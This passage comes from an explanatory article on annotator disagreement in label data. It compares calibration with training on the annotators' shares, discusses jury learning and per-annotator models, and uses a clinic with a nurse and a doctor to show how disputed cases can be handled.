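| The same, with a fuller adjustment based on majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same, with an adjustment based on the workers' shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on the workers' shares and then adjusted | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.069 |

About half of the possible improvement came from making an overconfident model less sure of itself, which required no information about how the workers had split. Retraining on the shares added little. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, adjusting to the annotators' shares gained nothing beyond reducing overconfidence. The adjustment also worked almost as well with one worker's label per comment as with all five (both scores round to 0.146 in that test), so a project can make the adjustment with one opinion per case, though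 it needs several per case to check the result. None of these tests involved experts, and a panel of three would give only a rough idea of how their profession divides.

Predicted shares also don't show who holds which view. On the irony dataset, which records annotators' gender, a model trained on the shares matched both men's and women's judgments better, but the gap in accuracy between the two groups remained. A separate model of each annotator can represent such differences. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites several methods that model individuals or groups, and Bisharat and colleagues describe one called jury learning, in which a developer chooses whose judgments the system should follow. These methods require several labels from each person and a record of who gave each label, which most datasets lack. A clinic with one nurse and one doctor could easily collect both.

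The clinic would still have to choose between the two models' answers. Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook fits the setting, for example in a tool built for a crisis hotline. A general chatbot cannot do this reliably, because its next user could be curious or in danger. For the most disputed cases, Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behavior or review by a person. The software's own uncertainty may not identify those cases, since Bisharat and colleagues found that a model's confidence did not track human disagreement. The clinic would have to record the messages on which the nurse and the doctor disagreed, and send similar ones to both of them.
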